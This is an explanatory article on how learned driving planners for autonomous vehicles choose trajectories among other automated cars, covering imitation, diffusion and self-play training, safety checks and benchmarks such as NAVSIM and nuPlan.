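# Learned driving planners on roads shared by several autonomous vehicles: how they choose, how safety is built in, and how they are verified

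## What does a driving planner decide, and what changes when other cars plan too?

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle whose software steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver for at least part of a journey. The planner is the part of that software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed for the next few seconds. Engineers traditionally built planners from hand-written rules and numerical optimisation. Many newer planners are learned, meaning that a neural network is trained to drive using recordings of human drivers, practice in simulation, or both.

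Automated cars now share streets with one another as well as with people. The robotaxi company Waymo averaged 3.9 million driverless miles a week across the United States in the second quarter of 2026, while Tesla reached 558,000 in its best week, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). The two are nearly level in Austin, Texas, where Tesla logged 438,000 driverless miles in one October week, against a Waymo average of 406,000 that spring. A planner in Austin must therefore handle human drivers, cars running the same software and cars running a competitor's, sometimes at the same junction.

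### One left turn, from sensors to steering

Suppose a car is about to turn left across oncoming traffic, on a road where people drive on the right, with no green arrow to hold that traffic back. Engineers call this an unprotected left turn, and the car whose decisions are under discussion the ego vehicle. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (*From Operational Design Domain to Action*, 2026) list 21 driving behaviours and place this one among the few that demand a lot of steering and speed control at the same time, which they consider the hardest kind to specify and validate.

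*The Integration of Prediction and Planning in Deep Learning Automated Driving Systems* (Hagedorn, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual division of the work into perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception turns sensor data into a model of the scene, which might include a white SUV 60 metres away, approaching at 50 km/h, with a cyclist behind it. Prediction estimates where each may go. It might give the SUV an 80% chance of driving straight on, 15% of slowing down and 5% of turning off. Planning then picks one trajectory for the ego vehicle, a path with a time for every point. Control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

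In symbols, let X stand for the past states of the vehicles, Y for their future states, and I for the map and traffic signals. Prediction estimates a probability distribution, P(Y | X, I). Planning is a function with a single trajectory as its output:

Y_ego = f(X_ego, X_others, I, Y_others)

The last input is the forecast. If the software forecasts the SUV's motion before it plans, the forecast cannot depend on what the ego vehicle is about to do. Yet the SUV's driver may brake because the ego vehicle has started to turn. Hagedorn and colleagues therefore favour systems in which prediction and planning each depend on the other, though they found the sequential design still the most common.

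Companies disagree about how separate these steps should be. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing "end-to-end" networks that go from raw sensor data to steering commands, as Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports. Waymo also trains its components together, but its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system that keeps explicit objects and road layouts inside the model and passes each proposed trajectory to a separate checking layer. The label "end-to-end" does not cleanly separate the two approaches, because many research systems described that way also keep such intermediate structure, as Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*.

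### Inputs, outputs and timing

*Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes the inputs and outputs of Alpamayo 1, a planner from the chip maker Nvidia. The planner takes the four most recent images from each of four cameras, plus 16 of the car's own positions over the past 1.6 seconds. It produces a written line of reasoning and 64 pairs of numbers. Each pair gives an acceleration and a curvature (how tightly the path bends) for one tenth of a second, so the plan reaches 6.4 seconds ahead. An oncoming car at 50 km/h covers about 89 metres in that time.

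The ego vehicle does not drive the whole plan. It follows the first part, then replaces the plan with a new one based on fresher observations. How often this happens varies a good deal:

- *SV-WAM* (2026) presents a planner that fits, on a data-centre chip, within the half second that two plans a second allow.
- *FlashDrive* (2026) reports cutting the time per plan of a later Alpamayo version from 717 to 151 milliseconds, or from 1.4 to 6.6 plans a second.
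- *AUGUstus* (2026) reports 83 milliseconds on a real vehicle, about 12 plans a second.
- *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) describes a real vehicle whose whole loop, from camera image to command, runs 20 times a second.

The oncoming car at 50 km/h moves ten metres in 717 milliseconds and a little over one metre in 83 milliseconds. The need to decide quickly also limits how much reasoning a planner can put into words. The AUGUstus model needs about 4.5 seconds to write out an explanation of its choice, so its fast configuration omits the explanation.

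### Policy, state, action, reward and constraint

Most research on learned planners uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definitions, which apply to the left turn as follows.

The state, s, is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, including all positions and speeds, the signals, and what each driver intends. The observation, o, is the part of the state that the ego vehicle's sensors detect. A cyclist hidden behind the SUV is in the state but not in the observation. An action, a, is what the ego vehicle does in the next step, such as braking, creeping forward or accelerating into the turn. A policy, π(a | o), maps an observation to an action or to probabilities of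 actions. In a learned planner, the policy is a neural network.

The reward, r, is a number that the training program hands out after each step. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of future rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

A safety constraint is a condition that the ego vehicle must satisfy regardless of its other objectives. An example is staying at least two metres from every other road user. Engineers often write the constraint as a safety margin, a number that is negative when the condition is violated and zero or more otherwise. In this example, the margin is the distance to the nearest road user minus two metres.

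Rewards and constraints can lead to different decisions. Suppose a planner loses 100 points for a collision and one point for each second of waiting. A turn that saves five seconds at a 2% risk of collision has an expected gain of three points, so a policy that maximises reward will take it. A constraint that forbids a collision risk above one in a million rules out the turn, regardless of the delay. Constraints are also difficult to apply because the ego vehicle cannot know where the others will go. Even a formula for a safe distance depends on an assumption about how hard the other car may brake or accelerate.

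### When the other drivers are also deciding

The definitions so far have one decision maker, the ego vehicle, and treat the SUV as part of the environment, which changes with certain probabilities. This works while the SUV's behaviour stays the same. It fails when the SUV has a policy too, because each vehicle's best action then depends on the other's.

The model for this setting is a Markov game with N decision makers. Each has its own action set, reward and partial observation of a shared state, and the probability of the next state depends on all N actions. Li and colleagues add that each agent's pursuit of its own long-term return also affects what the others learn. No agent can evaluate a policy in isolation, because the same policy can be excellent against one set of opponents and dangerous against another.

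The left turn makes a small example. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) describes earlier research that gives each side two options:

| | Oncoming car keeps driving | Oncoming car slows down |
|---|---|---|
| **Ego vehicle turns** | Likely collision | Ego vehicle clears the junction; the other loses a few seconds |
| **Ego vehicle waits** | Oncoming car passes; ego vehicle loses a few seconds | Both lose time, and may end up waiting for each other |

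Two of the four outcomes are fine, but neither car can bring about either one alone. If both cars keep waiting, they deadlock.

A planner can make small movements that help reveal whether an oncoming driver is willing to yield. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) tests a planner that probes in this way before it commits to a left turn. In 20 simulated turns, it had no collisions and one deadlock. In the paper's illustrated example, one rival method deadlocked and another waited needlessly. The idea seems sound, but 20 runs is a small sample. A planner that crashed in one turn out of ten would still get through 20 without a collision about 12% of the time.

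### What a planner may assume about the others

How far probing or any other tactic works depends on who is in the other car. Four cases call for different assumptions.

When one automated car drives among human drivers, its planner can draw on large records of how people drive. It may expect most drivers to brake if they see a crash coming, but may not assume that any particular driver will. Some of the training examples in *DriveFoundry* (2026) address this. An oncoming car that flashes its headlights may be giving way or giving a warning, so the flash does not count as permission. Similarly, when the first oncoming car has passed, the planner cannot assume that the traffic behind it has cleared.

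**Several cars running the same policy.** Two cars from one fleet can each assume that the other chooses by the same function. This helps each predict the other, but only imperfectly, because their sensors cover different parts of the scene. If the policy involves no chance, two identical cars in mirror-image positions will also take the same action, so both will go or both will wait. *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a related remedy from robotics called Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles, in which each agent assumes that the other will do its share of the avoiding. This reduces the back-and-forth that occurs when two agents each react to the other's last move. The assumption is reasonable when both agents run the method, but risky when only one does.

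When another car comes from a different maker, the planner has no access to that car's policy or goals. Predictions based on records of human driving may be wrong, since a driverless car may brake earlier or wait longer than a person would. The planner's predictions can rely on physics and, with less confidence, on traffic law. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) reports that bystanders have already filmed a face-off between a Zoox, a Waymo and a Tesla.

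**Cars that communicate.** V2X is radio communication between vehicles, or between vehicles and roadside equipment. SAE International, the engineering body that also defines the levels of driving automation, distinguishes four kinds of cooperation in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2020). In status sharing, a car broadcasts facts such as its position. In intent sharing, it broadcasts its planned trajectory. In agreement seeking, vehicles negotiate a joint plan, for example for a merge. In prescriptive cooperation, a vehicle follows instructions. Each kind lets a planner assume more than the one before, but only about vehicles that have the equipment, which excludes the cyclist behind the SUV, and only if messages arrive on time and are true.

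### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

The easiest way to test a planner is to give it recorded traffic, ask for a trajectory and measure how far that trajectory is from the human driver's. This is called an open-loop test because the planner's output does not affect the scene. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares it to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic moves but does not react to the newcomer.

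In a closed-loop test, the ego vehicle carries out the planner's actions, usually in simulation, and each action changes the next observation. Errors can therefore compound, as *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) explains. A planner that starts its turn half a metre too wide has to continue from that position, which may be one that no recorded driver was ever in.

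nuPlan, a widely used benchmark built on real driving data, offers an open-loop mode and two closed-loop modes, one in which the other cars react and one in which they do not, according to *Sequence of Expert* (2025). The non-reactive mode falls between the other two, because the ego vehicle drives freely while the others repeat their recorded paths. The oncoming SUV will then drive into a turning car that any real driver would have braked for, so this mode is a poor test of negotiation. Reactive traffic can also mislead, since simulated drivers may be unstable or unrealistic, which *DriveE2E* (2025) notes in explaining why it uses recorded paths.

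Whether an updated planner seems good enough to release can depend on the test used. *ContinualDrive* (2026) examined twelve retraining runs of a planner named PlanTF to determine which updated versions should be released. Two release rules based on open-loop error approved six runs each, seven different runs in all. All seven scored below the original planner on every closed-loop measure, although the drop was clear of statistical noise in only three. Open-loop error ranked the runs in roughly the same order as closed-loop driving did, but it could not be used to determine whether an update was better than the version it would replace.

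### Right on average and still unsafe

One reason for such reversals is that a planner trained to copy drivers can average their choices. Guan and colleagues observe that a driver at an unprotected turn may reasonably wait, creep or go. Suppose that half of the recorded drivers waited at the line and the other half were 12 metres further on after four seconds. A network trained to minimise its average squared error will predict the mean, six metres, which puts the car in the middle of the oncoming lane, where none of the recorded drivers was at that moment. Planners that output several candidate trajectories with probabilities avoid this averaging, but they still have to rank the candidates correctly.

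Averages over many situations also hide failures, because more caution in easy cases can improve the average without preventing crashes in hard ones. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on 273 unprotected left turns. In 245 of them, it received the most cautious rating for time to collision, the time left before impact if nobody changes course. But it crashed seven times and failed the test. All seven crashes were in hard cases that began with 1.11 seconds or less to a collision, though the car avoided contact in some other runs with similarly little time. Two of the cases produced a crash in two separate runs, which points to a repeatable weakness.

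### Three levels of safety claim

Calling a planner "safe" can refer to one action, to one vehicle over time, or to the whole traffic scene. An action that the planner judges safe can still lead to a crash, as happened in San Francisco in June 2022. A driverless car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, was making an unprotected left turn when another car approached at about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane for buses and right turns. Cruise's software predicted that the other car would turn right into the Cruise vehicle's path, and braked hard. The other car went straight and hit the Cruise vehicle's rear right side. *GM startup Cruise recalls and revises self-driving software after crash* (Shepardson, 2022) reported that two people were injured and that the recall covered 80 vehicles.

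Cruise maintained in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, that braking was the option with the least potential for a serious collision at that moment. The police put most of the fault on the speeding driver. Both points may be right, but they concern one action. A claim about how the vehicle behaves over time must also cover its earlier decisions, including the decision to enter the junction. Cruise concluded that its updated software would have chosen a different path and avoided the crash.

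A claim about the whole scene is harder to establish than a claim about one car. Two cars may each satisfy every constraint on their own behaviour yet block a junction by waiting for each other indefinitely. A car that brakes hard may protect itself but leave the driver behind with no room to stop. To rule out such outcomes, an engineer needs assumptions about every vehicle present, and in mixed traffic most of those vehicles run someone else's software or are driven by people.

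## How does a learned planner choose what to do next?

A planner's assumptions about other cars take effect when it selects a trajectory. Hagedorn and colleagues split that selection into a generator, g, which proposes trajectories, and a selector, h, which picks one:

Y_ego = h(g(X_ego, X_others, I))

Planners differ mainly in how much they rely on generating candidate trajectories and how much on selecting among them. A planner that copies drivers usually proposes one trajectory, so it doesn't need a selector. A scoring planner may start from hundreds of candidates and learn mainly how to choose among them. Diffusion planners and language models are more complex generators, and engineers can add a scorer to either.

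### Copying recorded drivers

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded drivers. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the network receives what a car's sensors detected and produces a trajectory, and training reduces the gap between that trajectory and the one the human drove:

L(θ) = average of ‖f_θ(o) − Y_human‖²

Here θ stands for the network's weights, o for the observation and f_θ(o) for the planned trajectory. Nobody has to write a reward, which helps because much of good driving is hard to put into a formula. *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025) gives the example of a large puddle. Most drivers can quickly tell whether to drive through it or move into an empty oncoming lane, but a programmer would struggle to specify how much worse one option is than the other.

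However, the objective has no term for the consequences of an action, and a network can reduce its error by learning the wrong cause. *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026) estimates that 30 seconds of sensor input is roughly two billion tokens, or units of data. From these, Tesla's network must produce two tokens, the next steering and acceleration commands. Among so many inputs, something irrelevant, such as moving tree branches, may happen to coincide with braking.

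Small errors also compound in closed-loop driving. A car at 50 km/h with its heading one degree off drifts 24 centimetres sideways each second, or 73 centimetres in three seconds. The further it drifts from the recorded positions, the larger its next error is likely to be.

In the worst case, one mistake takes the car into unfamiliar situations where every later step is wrong too. If ε is the chance of a mistake at each step in familiar situations and T is the number of steps, the expected number of mistakes can then reach εT(T + 1)/2, compared with εT if mistakes had no after-effects. For ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, which is ten seconds at ten decisions a second, that is about 5 mistakes instead of 0.1. Real planners often recover from mistakes, so this is an upper limit.

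Engineers can reduce the problem by shifting the car's recorded position and training the network to return, or by letting the policy drive during training. Waymo also uses data from its own fleet. Software flags poor driving, and engineers generate better alternatives to use as new training data. Reinforcement learning, including self-play, addresses the problem more directly because the policy is trained on the results of its own actions.

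### Scoring many candidates

A scoring planner estimates how well each candidate path would turn out and chooses the one with the best score. The candidates may be fixed paths distilled from many recorded drives, or paths that a network proposes for the current scene.

Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Steering*, built such a scorer around an existing planner, Drive-JEPA, whose weights they left unchanged. Drive-JEPA proposes 32 paths, and they added 256 fixed ones. For training, a simulator marked each candidate on nine counts, including collisions and progress. The scorer learned to predict those marks by minimising the binary cross-entropy:

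L = −Σ [y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)]

Here y is the simulator's score and ŷ the predicted score, both between 0 and 1. The penalty is heaviest for a prediction that is confident and wrong. Unlike a behaviour-cloning network, the scorer learns from bad trajectories as well as good ones. However, it can choose only among the candidates it receives, and the accuracy of its scores depends on how realistic the simulator's traffic is.

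### Turning noise into a trajectory

Diffusion and flow planners are designed to avoid averaging the behaviour of drivers who wait and drivers who go. They start with a random trajectory and adjust its points over several steps until they form a drivable path. Different starting noise can produce different manoeuvres, so the car waits in some samples and goes in others.

To train a flow planner, engineers take a recorded trajectory Y, a random one Z₀ and a number t between 0 and 1, and mix them:

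Z_t = (1 − t)Z₀ + tY

The network v_θ learns the direction from the noise to the recorded trajectory:

L(θ) = average of ‖v_θ(Z_t, t, o) − (Y − Z₀)‖²

To plan, the software draws new noise and follows v_θ from t = 0 to t = 1. Because the network is trained with squared error, it still averages over recorded trajectories, but only those compatible with the partly formed path. As the path takes shape, fewer trajectories remain compatible, until all that remain follow the same manoeuvre. A diffusion planner works similarly, except that its network usually learns to predict the noise, which the software then removes in stages.

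Each step needs another run of the network, which takes time. *DriveVer* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes how one such planner, DiffusionDrive, needs only two steps because it starts near typical trajectories. Both methods still learn from recordings of human driving, so their errors can still compound. A sample is also just one plausible human choice, and it may not be the safest available.

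### Adding written reasoning

A vision-language-action model extends a language model that can interpret images so that it also produces driving actions. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026) describes one with 8.2 billion parameters in the language model and 2.3 billion in a diffusion-based trajectory decoder.

Training usually combines two objectives. The trajectory part can use the flow or diffusion loss above. For the reasoning, the model learns to predict each word w_i of an example explanation from the observation and the words before it:

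L_text = −Σ log p_θ(w_i | w₁, …, w_{i−1}, o)

Developers may then add reinforcement learning, as Nvidia did for the 34-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super.

The main attraction of using a language model in a planner is its general knowledge. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle beside physically clear lanes, where a language model can signal that the car should turn around or take another route. But the model's written explanation may have little to do with the action. Jain and colleagues cite an experiment in which small changes to the images altered an earlier Alpamayo model's actions but not its stated reasons. Some of the altered actions caused collisions.

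### Forecasting a driver who is reacting to you

All these designs need some way to predict how other vehicles will respond. Suppose the ego vehicle is on a slip road and is planning to join a motorway just ahead of car B.

A planner that predicts first and plans afterwards forecasts vehicle B's path from B's past motion. B has had no reason to slow down, so the planner predicts that it will keep its speed, and the ego vehicle waits. Hagedorn and colleagues call the resulting plans underconfident.

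The planner can condition its forecast on the ego vehicle's plan by making a separate forecast, P(Y_B | X, I, Y_ego), for each of its own candidates. If the ego vehicle merges, the forecast may show B braking. This removes the timidity but can produce aggressive driving, because almost any plan looks safe if the other driver is always predicted to prevent the crash.

A network can also predict all the vehicles jointly, so that no forecast has two cars in the same gap. But if the planner then selects the joint future it rates highest, it assumes that the other vehicles will behave as that future requires. Hagedorn and colleagues point out that the other drivers may want something else, though they consider the assumption valid when vehicles communicate and negotiate a shared plan.

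Game-theoretic planning gives each driver a separate objective. A common solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither driver can do better by changing only their own plan. The merge, like the left turn, has two equilibria, one with each car going first, and the theory does not determine which will occur. A planner can choose between them by treating one driver as the leader, who commits first, but making the ego vehicle the leader brings back the overconfidence.

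**Level-k reasoning** limits how far each driver thinks about the other's thinking. A level-0 driver ignores the other car, and each higher level responds to a driver one level below. A level-1 ego vehicle waits if it assumes that a level-0 B will hold its speed. A level-2 ego vehicle merges if it assumes that a level-1 B will brake because B expects a level-0 ego vehicle to merge regardless. The result therefore depends on what level-0 drivers are assumed to do and on the number of levels. GameFormer, a planner that Hagedorn and colleagues review, uses this idea in a network that repeatedly updates the forecast for each vehicle based on the previous round.

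Contingency planning prepares a response to each of several possible futures. The number of futures grows quickly with every decision, so planners limit how many they consider. One planner, DTPP, considers five outcomes in its first stage and six after each of those, or 30 futures in all.

### One merge with two possible responses

Suppose B has an 80% chance of making room and a 20% chance of closing the gap. The costs below are invented and combine delay, discomfort and danger.

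| Plan | B makes room (80%) | B closes the gap (20%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge now | 2 | 100 | 21.6 |
| Drop back and merge behind B | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Stay in lane for one second, then merge if B makes room or drop back if not | 4 | 13 | 5.8 |

A predict-then-plan system that uses only the most likely forecast will merge now, at an apparent cost of 2. One that weighs both forecasts but must still commit to a single trajectory will drop back, because the expected cost of doing so is 10, compared with 21.6 for merging now. Staying in lane for a second doesn't help the second system, because it would have to decide in advance what to do afterwards.

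A contingency planner can choose the plan with the cost of 5.8. Hagedorn and colleagues give the general rule for selecting a plan i when the others may respond in ways j:

choose the i that minimises max_j c_short(i, j) + Σ_j p_j c_long(i, j)

The first term makes the planner prepare for the worst response in the near future. The second averages over later responses, when the car can still adapt. A pure worst-case planner applies the maximum throughout and would drop back here, since 10 is less than 13 or 100.

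*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a rule that two branches of such a plan must contain the same actions until the car can tell which one it is in. Without this rule, the optimiser could have the car begin merging at once in the favourable branch, before the car can tell how B will respond. The car carries out only the first shared action before updating the whole tree.

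In this example, the choice depends little on an accurate forecast. If p is the probability that B makes room, the contingency plan has an expected cost of 13 − 9p. It is better than dropping back when p is above one third, and better than merging at once unless p exceeds about 98%. This advantage depends on B revealing its response before the slip road ends. The plan also does not protect against a response missing from the tree, such as B changing lanes.

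### Predicting that nobody will yield

Now suppose the motorway is busy, with cars two seconds apart, and the ego vehicle needs a four-second gap. If the planner predicts that no driver will make room, it will find no gap, and the car will stop at the end of the slip road. Human drivers can merge because someone usually makes room when they indicate.

Allowing for everything other cars could do has the same effect. At 90 km/h, cars two seconds apart are 50 metres apart. If each car might brake or accelerate at 3 m/s², after four seconds it could be up to 24 metres behind or ahead of its expected position. Once the length of the cars is included, every metre of the lane could be occupied, so no merge passes a strict safety check.

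Robotics researchers call this the frozen robot problem, which Zheng and colleagues trace to Trautman and Krause (2010). To avoid freezing, a planner should estimate how likely others are to yield if the ego vehicle signals or edges forward, and keep a way out in case they don't. It would be dangerous to assume that everyone will yield.

### What the benchmark scores count

NAVSIM v2, a widely used benchmark, starts from real driving scenes. The planner receives camera images and produces one four-second trajectory, which a simulator drives and scores. The score, known as EPDMS, multiplies four checks by a weighted average:

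EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

The checks cover at-fault collisions (NC), staying on the drivable area (DAC), driving direction (DDC) and traffic lights (TLC). A zero on any check makes the overall score zero. The average covers progress (EP), time to collision (TTC), lane keeping (LK), and comfort both within a plan (HC) and between successive plans (EC).

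The harder test set, navhard, adds simulated follow-up scenes close to where a plan would have taken the car, and multiplies the score on the original scenes by the score on the follow-ups. Jain and colleagues report that published scores for camera-based planners range from 36.9 to 56.3 out of 100. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, scored 56.6, but it receives the true positions of everything around it.

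Comparing the two stages also helps measure how well planners cope with their own errors. The unmodified Drive-JEPA failed at least one hard check in 8.7% of the real scenes and 28.6% of the follow-up scenes. Some of the increase may come from the artificial images in the second stage. The same planner scored 87.9 on the ordinary test set, navtest, but 41.2 on navhard, so a high navtest score is weak evidence that a planner can recover from its errors. Older published scores are hard to compare with newer ones because a software correction in September 2025 raised results by two to seven points.

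NAVSIM is at best partly closed-loop, because the planner receives no new images during those four seconds. In the original version, the other vehicles also don't react to the planner, so the simulation cannot show whether B would have made room.

Two other benchmarks give the planner continuous control. Bench2Drive uses the CARLA driving simulator, and its driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by penalties for collisions and other infractions. Bench2Drive also measures the share of routes that a planner finishes in time without an infraction. interPlan adds obstacles such as roadworks and crashed vehicles to recorded nuPlan scenes, and scores safety, progress and comfort.

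### Checking a trajectory before driving it

DriveVer adds a small second network that examines the planner's output. It has 34 million parameters and receives images from four cameras, the car's speed and acceleration, the route command and the proposed trajectory. One output, p, estimates whether the trajectory needs correcting. The other, u, is a direction in which to move its points. When p exceeds 0.75, the software uses

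Y_refined = Y + 0.5u

He and colleagues trained the network on 14,000 scenes with 16 trajectories each. The target for p was 0 if a trajectory scored above 94.8, the human average on NAVSIM v1, and 1 otherwise. The target for u was the direction from the proposed trajectory to the human one, scaled to length one. If the coordinates are in metres, DriveVer moves no point by more than half a metre, so it can adjust a path slightly but cannot correct a bad decision to go.

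They attached it to four planners. The overall score below is PDMS, a simpler relative of EPDMS.

| Planner | Overall score | Collision score | Time-to-collision score | Progress score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 88.1 → 89.0 | 98.2 → 98.3 | 94.7 → 94.2 | 82.2 → 84.1 |
| AdaThinkDrive | 90.3 → 90.9 | 98.4 → 98.2 | 95.2 → 94.5 | 84.4 → 87.3 |
| ELF-VLA | 91.0 → 91.5 | 98.9 → 98.7 | 96.0 → 95.7 | 85.3 → 87.2 |
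| DrivoR | 93.7 → 93.8 | 99.0 → 99.0 | 96.7 → 96.6 | 90.0 → 90.1 |

He and colleagues present DriveVer as a way to improve safety, but these results offer little support for that. The time-to-collision score fell for all four planners, and the collision score fell for two of them. Most of the improvement seems to come from greater progress. On NAVSIM v2, the gains ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 points. The check takes 80 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, about as long as some planners need to produce an entire plan.

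Jain and colleagues tested a different kind of check. For each scene, a language model wrote a fact sheet that included the traffic light, the vehicle ahead and the free distance. Five rules then removed any Drive-JEPA path that contradicted the sheet, for example by crossing the stop line at a red light.

This raised the navhard score from 41.2 to 43.6. To test whether the facts caused the gain, the researchers also changed the path in the same scenes without using any facts. The fact check scored 2.0 points higher than this control, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.1 to 4.2, so the benefit of the facts remains uncertain. With exact facts from maps and annotations, the margin was 3.6 points and the interval excluded zero.

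Giving the facts to learned components did not improve scores. A network that re-ranked the paths scored 35.5 with the facts and 36.7 without them, and a retrained version of the planner's output stage scored 39.4 with them and 40.8 without. Neither difference was statistically clear, and both designs were weak, scoring below the original planner.

The rules let an engineer trace every intervention to a stated fact, but that fact may be wrong. The simulator confirmed it in only 40% of the 1,221 navhard scenes that the check changed, and the language model missed about a third of red lights in real images. The path scorer, which uses no stated facts, raised the score far more, from 41.2 to 50.7.

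### What companies have disclosed about their planners

*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) found that developers often limit learning to higher-level choices, such as whether to change lanes, and leave the trajectory to conventional methods. Waymo, Tesla, Wayve and Nvidia have all extended learning beyond those choices.

Waymo's model has three parts. A fast encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data. A slower language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. A decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's trajectory. To fit the model in the car, Waymo trains large versions and then trains smaller models to reproduce their behaviour, a process called distillation. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows the same three parts.

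Tesla's single network outputs driving commands, and it can also output detected objects, road boundaries or an explanation in words. Engineers use these extra outputs to find faults. In a 2025 talk, Elluswamy described using longer reasoning only when a situation needs it, because it adds delay.

In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, calls a single-network design "wildly inadequate to go to full autonomy safely and at scale". Tesla's driverless services in Austin, Houston and Dallas show that such a design can at least operate without a driver, though they have driven far fewer miles than Waymo's. Neither company says in its account whether its planner changes its forecast of another car based on what the ego vehicle intends to do, which the merge example depended on.

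Wayve, a British company, also promotes a single network. Understanding AI noticed that Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", but could not find out how it works. Wayve sells its software to several car makers, including Nissan, according to Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. Cars of different brands may therefore run closely related planners.

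Nvidia publishes its Alpamayo models for others to build on. *NVIDIA unveils Alpamayo family to advance safe, reasoning-based autonomous driving* reports that they are meant to be used to train smaller models that run in the car. Test results for a full-size Alpamayo model may therefore not hold for the version a manufacturer installs.

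## What do planners learn by practising among copies of themselves?

Recorded traffic does not show how another car would respond to a merge that no human driver attempted. Self-play simulates such responses. It is reinforcement learning in which copies of the policy also drive the other cars, so every car in the scene can react. The policy drives almost at random at first, and the traffic around it improves at the same rate.

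### One policy in every car

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several decision makers learn in the same environment. Each car could have its own network, but self-play systems for driving usually use one network for all of them. The network takes one car's observation and destination as input and outputs that car's action, so cars in different positions can act differently even though they share the same weights. A scene with 100 cars also gives the network experience from all 100.

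The usual training method is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It trains the policy together with a critic, a network that estimates V(o), the return a car can expect from its present situation. After each action, the software compares the outcome with that estimate:

A = r + γV(o′) − V(o)

Here o′ is the next observation. The result, A, is called the advantage, and it is positive when the action turned out better than the critic expected. (Most systems blend this comparison over several steps.) PPO then changes the policy to maximise

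average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. Suppose the policy crept forward at a junction, an action it had given a 10% probability, and the advantage was positive. With the common setting ε = 0.2, raising the probability above 12% earns nothing more in that round of training. The policy therefore changes in small steps.

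The critic is needed only during training, so it can use information that no car will have on the road. In the left turn, the input to a critic that sees the whole scene would include the cyclist behind the SUV, so the critic could distinguish a bad decision from bad luck. After training, each car drives with the policy alone, using its own sensors. Researchers call this centralised training with decentralised execution. The extra information is optional, and Gigaflow, the best-known self-play system for driving, gives its critic the same limited view as its policy.

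### Why the problem keeps shifting

Self-play is a Markov game, so what happens after the ego vehicle's action a also depends on the other cars' actions, b:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

The physics in the last term stays the same, but π changes with every update. Early in training, turning left in front of an oncoming car usually ends in a crash, because that car drives almost at random. Once oncoming cars have learned to brake, the same turn succeeds and training makes it more likely. Old experience therefore goes out of date, and a critic that was accurate may become inaccurate. PPO reduces this problem by taking small steps and using fresh data, but it does not guarantee that the cars will settle on good behaviour.

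The shifting also helps, because the partners become harder to surprise as the policy becomes more skilled. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) tracked this in a test where an obstruction forced several motorway lanes into one. After 100 million steps of experience, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions, but only those on the right got through. The cars began to merge at five billion steps, and all of them got through reliably at 100 billion.

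### Gigaflow's 1.6 billion kilometres

That paper introduced Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple that runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. One training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a machine with eight graphics processors. The authors estimate that this costs less than $5 per million kilometres, or under $8,000 for the whole run.

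The worlds are simple and use no human recordings or scripted situations. The software stretches, shears and flips eight synthetic maps, with 136 km of road in total, into 128 variants. Each road user gets random destinations and a reward with nine terms, which cover events such as reaching the goal, colliding, leaving the road, crossing a red light and braking uncomfortably hard.

The weights on most of these terms are random too. One car may have a collision weight near 3 and another a weight near 0, so some drive cautiously, some run red lights and a few drive against traffic. The policy receives only its own car's weights, so it must cope with other drivers without knowing their priorities. The researchers also had up to 5% of cars occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. After training, an engineer can choose a driving style by setting the weights.

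Gigaflow's policy had never practised on the benchmarks below:

| Test | Gigaflow | Best rival in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, reactive traffic (score) | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| CARLA Leaderboard 1.0 routes (score) | 93 | 90 |
| CARLA Longest6 routes (score) | 92 | 83 |
| Waymax, built on Waymo recordings (collision rate) | 0.43% | 4.59% |

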